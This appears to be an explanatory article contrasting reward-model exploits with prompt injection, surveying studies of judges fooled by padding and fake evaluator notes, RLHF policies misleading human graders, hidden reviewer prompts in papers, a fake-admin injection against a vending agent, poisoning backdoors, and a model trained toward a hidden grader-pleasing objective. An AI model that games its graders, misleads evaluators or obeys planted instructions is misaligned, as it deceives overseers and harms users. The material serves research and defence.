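A policy may also find a feature that many judges overrate. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before a user's question. A second, unchanged model read the preamble and the question and wrote the answer. A judge, Command R+, scored the answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the preamble, and that score was the first model's reward.

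With Command R7B writing the answers, the preambles raised the average score on MT-Bench from 7.29 to 7.93. They also raised the scores from three judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | No preamble | Trained preambles | Phrase found by an earlier search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
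| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 8.94 |

Transfer was weaker on a different benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the gain was 3.5 points out of 100 with Command R+ and 1.2 with GPT-4.

The answers themselves had hardly improved. Across the models tested, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 45.9% without the preambles and 44.2% with them. Human experts who didn't know which answers were which rated them 6.22 and 6.24 on average. The answers written with preambles had a clearer layout, with reasoning split into headed paragraphs, and Alazraki and colleagues suggest that this alone may account for the higher scores.

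The last column of the table shows the effect of a phrase that earlier researchers had built by searching for words that raised another judge's scores. The phrase raised Command R+'s scores slightly but lowered the other three judges' scores. This fits the idea that exploits based on meaning or presentation transfer better than exploits based on token patterns. Many judges learned from similar text and human preferences, so they may all give higher scores to tidy reasoning. There is no particular reason for a token sequence that raises one judge's scores to raise another's.

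The comparison involves only one phrase, so it is weak evidence for such a general rule. Readable exploits don't always transfer either. In the same tests, invented citations and false claims that most people liked an answer lowered the scores from all three unseen judges.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

If judges made mistakes independently, an exploit of one would rarely fool another. Two studies have measured how correlated judges' mistakes are, but both used ordinary test items, so they don't show how often a particular exploit transfers.

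Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

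$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%.

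Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions, because Kohli chose many questions that people disagreed on. But the judges were also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where they were right 93% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on preference data. Five open models with two prompts each made ten judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

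A correlation can be turned into the chance that a second judge misses an error. If two judges each err on a share $p$ of items and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{second is wrong} \mid \text{first is wrong}) = p + \rho(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 0.08 and $\rho$ at 0.56, when one of these frontier judges is wrong, another would also be wrong about 60% of the time. The correlation between frontier and open judges was only 0.07. At their average error rates, a frontier judge would be wrong on about 14% of the items that an open judge gets wrong, only slightly more than its usual 11%.

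Using judges from different developers didn't make their errors less correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues didn't establish why frontier judges err together. To test whether reinforcement learning might be responsible, they trained three open models with GRPO, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

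Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could account for part of the overlap. Where a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of labels were wrong, three otherwise independent judges with an 8% error rate would show a correlation of about 0.23. That is well below 0.56, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

Committees of judges can be useful against exploits despite these correlations. Maloyan and Namiot found that their texts succeeded 15–27% of the time against committees of five different models and 10–19% of the time against committees of seven. An exploit has to fool much of a committee to change its verdict, and many of these texts failed on many of the judges. The exploits in Liu and colleagues' experiments worked much more consistently, so a committee might offer less protection against them.

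### Human graders

A reward model trained on human preferences may inherit people's weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the reward model may also mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 45 paid evaluators. In one task, a policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a policy wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check each one.

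Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many answers were correct. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose by 24 points on story questions, from 41% to 65%, when the reward model was trained for that task, and by 18 points on programs. Evaluators reported that the trained policies invented evidence, argued consistently for false conclusions, and wrote programs that were harder to read.

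Researchers often cited the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined its code and found serious problems. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy saw fewer than 500 during training, which left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to determine the answer. The policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.

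The critics reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, full stories and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the new setup with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy didn't improve, but it may not be the only reason the policy got worse. The critics didn't repeat the other story experiment, the programming experiment or the tests with people.

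*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argued that shortening inputs is common in practice. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it weakens the evidence for transfer less. The evaluators could consult the story, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the policy after it had learned to persuade a reward model. The result probably applies when a policy can't do the task, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, and its grader can't check the work.

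Some exploits that fool a judge don't fool people. The experts in the preamble study gave no extra credit for the tidier layout, and Liu and colleagues recognised the false refusals as soon as they read them.

### Using a second grader as a check

A second grader is more informative when it disagrees with the first, as the panel did with the weak judge in the rubric experiments. Agreement between two graders is much weaker evidence that a response is good if they share weaknesses, because the same exploit could fool both.

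A second grader can lack independence even if it was kept out of the policy's training. Liu and colleagues never used their gold grader to reward a policy, but its reasoning had shaped the judges that did. A better check would use a grader that supplied neither labels nor reasoning to the training judge. Choosing a model from another company is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because frontier judges often err together. An open judge's errors overlap less with a frontier judge's, but it makes more errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but chose the better answer 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

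Giving the second grader a different task can reveal problems that using a different model doesn't. For instance, the panel in the rubric experiments switched from favoring the trained policy to disfavoring it when the rubric was removed. Reference answers or tests can also help where they exist, because they don't depend on how convincing an answer sounds.

Reading a sample of answers takes less work, and it exposed an exploit that both the gold grader and a public benchmark had rewarded. A good time to do this would be after a sudden rise in scores late in training, like the one after step 700 in that experiment. For longer or more technical answers, readers also need the source material and enough time, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators made many mistakes when they had only a few minutes.

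## How does this differ from prompt injection against a deployed assistant?

An exploit leads a grader to misjudge how good an answer is, while a prompt injection leads an assistant to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Prompt injection usually happens after training, when the assistant reads messages, web pages or files, and the person who wrote the injected text usually wants something. Both rely on text that gets an unwanted response from a language model, but they differ in who writes the text, how the writer finds it, who is harmed and how long the effect lasts.

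### Instructions and data in one stream

An assistant's input combines text from several sources. The application's developer writes a system prompt describing the assistant's job, and the user adds a request. If the assistant opens a file or searches the web, the application adds the results. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model processes every part in the same way.

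In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type a piece of a command and change what the database does. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. However, one GPT-3 model already took its instructions and input separately, and injections in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought that such a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model designs.

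In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison with SQL injection can also mislead. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so developers can fix SQL injection by keeping the two apart, but a language model makes no such distinction. He therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

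Developers train models to distinguish between sources of text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy OpenAI uses, which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above the results of searches and other tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source. But the model learns this ranking through training, so it is only a tendency, and some texts can still overcome it.

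One reason prompt injection works seems to be that models infer where a text came from partly by how it is written. Willison describes research into "role confusion", in which a model mistakes one part of its input for another. Rewording attack texts so that they looked less like the part of the input they imitated cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%, although a person would read both versions as saying the same thing. An assistant can therefore mistake an official style for authority, much as a reward model can mistake a confident style for quality.

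### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the text where the assistant will read it, such as in a web page or an email. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates the two by whether the attacker needs to be able to send the model queries or only to control something it reads.

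David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter doesn't see the sentence, but the model reads it along with everything else. (The model here is also acting as a judge, and Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, review other injections aimed at judges.)

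The victim of an indirect injection may have done nothing unusual. Willison describes a flaw in Writer, an assistant that could summarise web pages and access its users' private documents. Kai Greshake, who with colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in 2023, and the security company PromptArmor found that hidden text on a web page could make the assistant leak parts of those documents when a user simply asked for a summary of the page. In a direct injection, by contrast, the user is the attacker, and the harm usually falls on whoever runs the application.

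### Where the definitions disagree

Security specialists agree about cases like these, but they define prompt injection differently, especially around jailbreaks. In August, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released a new edition of its list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, summarises the new definition. The table compares it with four others.

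| Source | What prompt injection is | How jailbreaks relate to it |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | An attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt | Separate, because a jailbreak targets the model's own safety filters |
| NIST | An attack that exploits this joining of texts | A jailbreak is a user's attack on the model's restrictions, and can also be an injection |
| OWASP | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A jailbreak is one kind of direct injection |
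| David C | A flaw in an application whose developer relies on a boundary that the model doesn't enforce | – |
| Wallace and colleagues | An attack that makes a model follow untrusted instructions against the intent of the developer or user | Separate |

Willison (2024) complains that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Under the post's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a user persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, and there is no application around the model. This is a jailbreak under any of these definitions that cover jailbreaks. It isn't prompt injection under Willison's definition, but OWASP counts it as prompt injection.

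Less controversially, an injection needn't be a jailbreak. An email that gets an assistant to forward its user's private messages is an injection, but forwarding messages breaks no safety rule.

An earlier version of OWASP's entry on prompt injection, *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, while the 2026 edition makes jailbreaking a subset. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the current definition also covers input from legitimate users who mean no harm. Under a definition this broad, even padding an answer to impress a judge might count as injection, because the judge's developer didn't intend length to affect the verdict. The narrower definitions are more useful for telling injections from exploits, because they require the model to follow an untrusted instruction, and padding contains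 no instruction.

### What an attacker can gain

An attacker gains little from an assistant that can only write text. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Willison recounts that users quickly began injecting instructions, getting the bot to reveal its prompt, which asked for a positive attitude towards remote work, and to post a threat against the president. The bot could only post replies, so the main damage was probably to the company's reputation.

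Tools make injections much more serious. David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools. If an assistant can read a calendar, an attacker might learn where its user will be. If it can also send email, the attacker might write to the user's contacts in the user's name.

NIST divides the harms of an indirect injection into three groups. The attacker may stop the assistant from working properly, for example by giving it a long, pointless task or telling it not to use one of its tools. The attacker may also make its output untrustworthy or obtain private information. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, are especially exposed because the result of each action becomes part of the input for the next. A long task gives an attacker more places to plant text and more actions to redirect.

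Wallace and colleagues tried this on a working system, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers over Slack, changed prices and ordered stock. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt injections. It had a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals:

- to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
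- to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
- to cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three. Its attack on the real agent used fake metadata to make a customer's message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent interpreted the request correctly but was wrong about who had sent it.

### How often injections succeed

In March 2025, NIST described the models of the time as highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. The best recent models resist injections much better. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained partly on attacks written by GPT-Red. The results below are for indirect injections.

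| Test | Author of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from a 2025 red-teaming challenge, replayed unchanged | People | None succeeded |
| New attacks in an internal copy of that challenge | GPT-Red | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, task sets and a type of task kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The first test is the easiest because the attacks were written for older models and couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6. In the second, GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how the model responded. When the target was GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in far more of the challenge's scenarios than human attackers had.

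The third test was designed to be hard. It includes whole classes of attack that had already succeeded. Where the researchers divided a set of attacks by strength, they trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. The failure rates of 11% to almost 50% therefore apply to selected attacks, not typical ones. Some of the failures also come from grading errors and ambiguous cases.

The 4% figure may be higher or lower than the rate in real use, depending on the application. The test left out protections outside the model, such as filters, which would lower the rate. But GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so it may be less resistant to an attacker that uses different methods. Injections, like reward model exploits, also don't always transfer between models. In an early experiment with nine target models, some attacks that GPT-Red had found on one model failed on others.

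A low rate can still be a problem if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.04, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 17 attempts and 87% after 50. The true chance is probably lower for a fixed set of attacks, since some targets will resist every attempt.

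A prompt injection that works 4% of the time may be enough for an outsider who sends the same email to 50 assistants and needs only one of them to comply. But training would discourage an exploit with the same success rate if the grader already accepts 20% of the policy's other answers.

Evidence from real incidents is less clear. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list, and Respan reports that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten by number of incidents alone. It ranked first because a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts to stop injections. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed or reported injections, or if attackers rarely tried them.

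### The two side by side

| | Exploit of a reward model | Prompt injection against an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The policy in training, or a researcher testing the grader | A user (direct) or a third party (indirect) |
| What reads it | The reward model | The deployed assistant |
| Does anyone intend harm? | Usually not | Usually the writer does |
| What feedback guides the search | A score for every answer | Signs of whether the assistant complied, which the writer may not see |
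| What counts as success | A high score for an answer that doesn't deserve it | The assistant follows an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator |
| Who suffers | The developer, then users of the trained model | The user, the operator or someone else the assistant can affect |
| How long the effect lasts | Training builds it into the policy's weights | Usually until the session ends |

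People can also attack training on purpose, so the difference in intent isn't simply a difference between training and deployment. NIST describes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. RLHF can be a target because developers may collect its data from many people. A poisoned example could teach the model to drop its safety rules whenever a chosen phrase appears. The attacker corrupts the training data, whereas a policy that finds an exploit takes advantage of an error already in the grader.

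The policy also gets far more feedback than most attackers do. It received 76,800 verdicts in each of Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Outsiders normally can't query the same reward model; for example, NIST's diagram of the InstructGPT pipeline marks it as "not released". Anyone can send text to a public assistant, but someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what an assistant did after reading it.

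Security researchers can give themselves much better feedback. GPT-Red had access to the target's actions, often with the probabilities of individual tokens, and to comments from judges. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each injection that worked. The kind of training that can accidentally lead a policy to exploit a reward model can therefore also be used to search for injections.

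GPT-Red's training also carried a risk of reward hacking. Wallace and colleagues explain that an attacker in training can cheat by editing parts of the scenario that a real attacker couldn't reach. They used programs and language models to check each attack, and invalid ones received no reward. An invalid attack that passed those checks would have exploited GPT-Red's grader, because it would have earned the reward without being a realistic injection.

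How long the effects last depends on where they are stored. A policy that has learned an exploit stores it in its weights, so it keeps writing the same kind of text after the developer stops using the reward model. An injection leaves the assistant's weights unchanged, so a new session without the injected text usually starts clean. The main exception is an assistant with long-term memory or a document store. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that an injection saved there affects every later session that reads it. Deleting the saved text should remove the injection, but not the consequences of what the assistant has already done.

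### Misjudged quality and mistaken authority

One way to tell the two failures apart is to imagine the same text coming from someone else. If a real administrator had sent the vending-machine agent the same request to cut a price to $0.50, the agent would have been right to comply, so only the sender made its response a mistake.

The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found would be a worthless answer no matter who wrote it, and the reward model's score would be just as wrong. During training, the source is never in doubt because every answer comes from the policy. A scalar reward model also cannot carry out an instruction, since it only outputs a number. Text that looks like an instruction may change that number, but only as any other text might.

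An assistant may do high-quality work while following an injected instruction. Suppose an injection gets it to send an attacker a summary of its user's private documents. The summary could be accurate and well written, and a reward model that looked only at the writing might rightly score it highly, so better judgement of quality wouldn't have prevented the attack. In contrast, a policy that pads its answers to exploit a reward model may follow every instruction from its user and operator. Better knowledge of who wrote a text wouldn't stop the reward model from overrating length.

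Jailbreaks usually differ from both reward model exploits and prompt injection. The model correctly identifies the request as coming from the user, and it may answer very well, but the developer's safety rules forbid the answer, generally no matter who asks.

### One sentence in three places

The sentence "This answer has been checked" is harmless in itself, but it can be used as a reward model exploit, a direct prompt injection or an indirect prompt injection. The figures and situations below are invented.

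A policy can learn this exploit during training. Suppose 2% of its answers end with the sentence, and the reward model adds 0.4 points whenever the sentence appears, whether or not anything was checked. In a group of four equally good answers, the three without the sentence score 2.0 and the one with it scores 2.4. The mean is 2.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so GRPO gives the answer with the sentence an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A bonus of 0.04 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

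A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily stop this. If a feature adds $b$ points to answers that are otherwise equally good, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the odds of that feature by

$$e^{b/\beta}$$

With $b$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is $e^8$, or about 3,000. The odds rise from 2:98 to about 61:1, so the sentence ends up in 98% of answers. The sentence is an exploit because it raises the score without making any answer more reliable. It contains no instruction, and nobody meant to deceive anyone. The harm occurs when users of the finished model trust unchecked answers.

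If a user pastes an answer into an ordinary chat, adds the sentence and asks for help with the grammar, nothing is wrong. The user is free to decide that the facts need no further checking.

Now suppose a company runs a help forum, and its system prompt tells an assistant to compare every submitted answer with the product manual before publishing it. A user adds the sentence to an untested answer, hoping the assistant will skip the comparison. If the assistant skips it because of the sentence, this harms the company and the forum's readers. This is a direct injection because the user has overridden the company's instruction, but it isn't a jailbreak because that instruction has nothing to do with the model's safety restrictions.

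A buyer asks an assistant to compare a supplier's questionnaire answers with the supplier's test certificates. The supplier has planted the sentence under one of the answers. If the assistant mistakes it for a note from the buyer and skips the comparison, the supplier has carried out an indirect injection, and the buyer may end up with a faulty product.

The assistant might instead recognise that the sentence came from the supplier and believe it. It would then have misjudged the supplier's honesty rather than its authority, but the buyer would see the same report either way. To look for the cause, the buyer could move the sentence into a passage clearly labelled as the supplier's claims. If the assistant then made the comparison, it had probably mistaken who wrote the note.

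If the supplier deletes the sentence, the assistant should check that answer normally the next time it reads the questionnaire. The policy that learned the sentence in training would keep adding it to 98% of its answers until the developer trained it not to.

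## When is text aimed at a grader a prompt injection?

It is easy to distinguish misjudged quality from mistaken authority when a scalar reward model scores a policy. It is harder with a judge, because a judge follows instructions and can mistake text in an answer for an instruction. Outsiders can also write such text, and some can even influence the training reward. Some models keep trying to please a grader after training ends.

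### Text found by searching against a judge

JudgeDeceiver, a 2024 attack, searches automatically for text that gets a judge to choose the attacker's answer over a competing one. Al Masoud and colleagues class it as prompt injection. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) compared JudgeDeceiver with other methods on two 3-billion-parameter judges. They attached each method's text to one of two answers and counted how often the judge switched to that answer.

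| Text attached to the answer | Qwen2.5 judge | Falcon3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful attack texts with their tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| A handwritten appeal to choose the answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| A search aimed directly at the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

Openly telling the judge what to choose rarely worked, while JudgeDeceiver and the direct search worked four to six times as often. This makes JudgeDeceiver an odd example of prompt injection, since the term suggests that the judge obeys an instruction. The success rate doesn't show whether the text it finds acts as a garbled instruction or just makes one verdict more probable, much as the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found raises a reward model's score.

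The results provide little evidence about current judges, because both models were small and the team didn't test whether the attacks still worked with the two answers in reverse order.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

An AI reviewer of research papers is also a grader, but its score affects whether a conference accepts a paper, not how a policy learns. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had used white text or tiny type to hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. The report, quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, identified 17 such papers, with lead authors from 14 institutions.

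*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because authors could include an instruction in the version under review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

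These are clear cases of indirect prompt injection, because a reviewer asks a model to assess a paper and the paper's author tries to override that request. One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this explanation, since a neutral instruction would have exposed those reviewers just as well, and the hidden instructions consistently favoured the authors. But Lin calls the practice "questionable" and doesn't assume malice, partly because the near-identical wording suggests that authors copied it from one another.

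The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was stricter. ICML's *Publication Ethics* states that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct. ICML barred reviewers from using language models to write reviews in 2025, but it argues that the ban doesn't excuse hidden prompts, just as bribing a reviewer is wrong even though reviewers shouldn't accept bribes. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

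Whether such an instruction works depends heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden line asking for a positive review. They then looked at the papers each model had originally rated below 8 out of 10. The table gives results for nine of the models, as ranges across three conferences.

| Model | Release | Low-rated papers whose score rose |
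|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 10–20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 8–22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 36–78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 75–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% |

Newer models weren't always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model tested, was one of the easiest to influence. The exact rates are hard to compare because each model had its own set of low-rated papers. GPT-5.4 rated about nine papers in ten below 8, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for only 13% to 44%. Some of the increases for the more resistant models may also be ordinary variation between runs.

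The user's request can also matter. Lin ran a small test and found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user asked the model for a negative review.

### The same technique in the organisers' hands

In 2026, ICML's own organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Normally only a language model would see the instruction, which told it to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right pair by chance.

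This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.

Most of the models that the organisers tried before the submission deadline followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, which is surprising given how well some models resisted the instructions in Li and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and set-ups, but the content of the instructions may also explain part of the gap. A request for a positive review looks more like manipulation than a request to include a harmless phrase does. If so, the models that resisted were ignoring instructions that looked suspicious, rather than reliably ignoring instructions from an unauthorised source.

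The organisers' text is a prompt injection in form, since a reviewer who gives a paper to a chatbot doesn't want the chatbot to insert telltale phrases. But ICML's rules allow hidden prompts that detect the use of language models, so a prompt injection isn't always misconduct.

It can also be hard to tell who wrote a hidden instruction. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used a similar method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer, saw the instructions after converting a paper's PDF to another format. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, but changed his mind after finding instructions in a second paper.

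### A note to the evaluator

A false note in an answer can mislead a judge about both the answer's quality and the note's source. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested this on 300 pairs of answers. The wrong answer in each pair ended with a note to the evaluator claiming that someone had checked the answer against the reference solution and that it deserved to win. Every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading that appeared in the answers.

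The test covered ordinary language models and 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text. The table shows how often adding the note reversed a correct verdict when the judge chose between two answers.

| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Language model | 0.4% |
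| d1-ultra | Decision model | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Language model | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Language model | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 2.3% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | Decision model | 3.4% |
| d1 | Decision model | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Decision model | 4.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 23.3% |
| Kev-4B | Decision model | 32.2% |
| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 49.0% |
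| Qwen3.5-4B | Language model | 77.3% |

The six decision models not shown had rates between 16.7% and 40.4%. The note reversed 24% to 33% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts, depending on how the question was asked.

The four frontier language models and five of the decision models resisted the note well. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't guarantee resistance, since Mercury-Decide was the most accurate decision model on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, but also the most vulnerable to the note. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant either. In the Kev family, the note reversed 23% of verdicts with 0.8 billion parameters, 32% with 4 billion and 36% with 9 billion. When the judges assessed each answer separately against a checklist, the rate fell with size, from 42% to 24% to 16%.

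Some judges seem to have treated the note as a warning sign. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the better answer 74.6% of the time without the note and 88.1% with it. The note reversed few of its correct verdicts and must have corrected more than half of its wrong ones. But only wrong answers carried the note, so distrusting it always helped. The test can't show whether these judges would also reject a good answer that contained such a note.

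Subramanian also tried two other texts, which help separate the possible causes. One relied on false authority, imitating a message from the system that runs the judge and ordering the judge to choose the answer. It reversed 8.8% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 42.8% of Qwen3.5-4B's. The other was a plain statement by the answer's author that the answer was correct. It used no false authority, yet it reversed 25.3% of Kev-4B's verdicts when the model scored answers one at a time.

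Kev-4B therefore seems more likely to accept a false claim about quality than to follow a false order, although the two figures come from different ways of asking. The evaluator's note may work mostly as an exploit against a judge like this, but the same words are a prompt injection if the judge takes them as a message from its operator.

### Outsiders who reach the training reward

An outsider can also change what a reward model prefers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a malicious annotator adds a secret word to some prompts and marks harmful answers to those prompts as better. A model trained on these comparisons can learn to ignore its safety rules whenever the word appears.

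The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the finished policy. A very small share of poisoned comparisons made the reward model less accurate when the secret word was present, but the policy changed reliably only when the share was around 5%. An individual annotator on a large project might struggle to poison that many. The study used open models that are now several generations old, so the threshold may not hold for current systems.

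*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) considers an attacker with less access, an ordinary user who can send prompts and rate the answers. If the developer later trains on those ratings, the user can influence how the model answers everyone. In the experiments, such feedback taught a model false facts, made it more likely to write insecure code and led it to repeat invented financial news. The attack depends on the developer not removing suspicious ratings before training. The experiments don't show that it would work against any commercial assistant.

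In both cases, the harm can occur without the attacker's text in the model's input. A user of the altered assistant may ask an innocent question and get a false answer with no planted text in the conversation. "Poisoning" is therefore a better name than "prompt injection", even when the attacker used prompts to produce the answers they rated.

### Models that try to please a grader after training

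Most learned exploits are specific habits, such as padding an answer. A model could also learn the general aim of doing whatever its grader rewards, and might then exploit a weakness that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic to practise detecting hidden aims (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. This training alone didn't make the model exploit the biases more. The researchers then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of them, while filtering out examples where the other five could apply.

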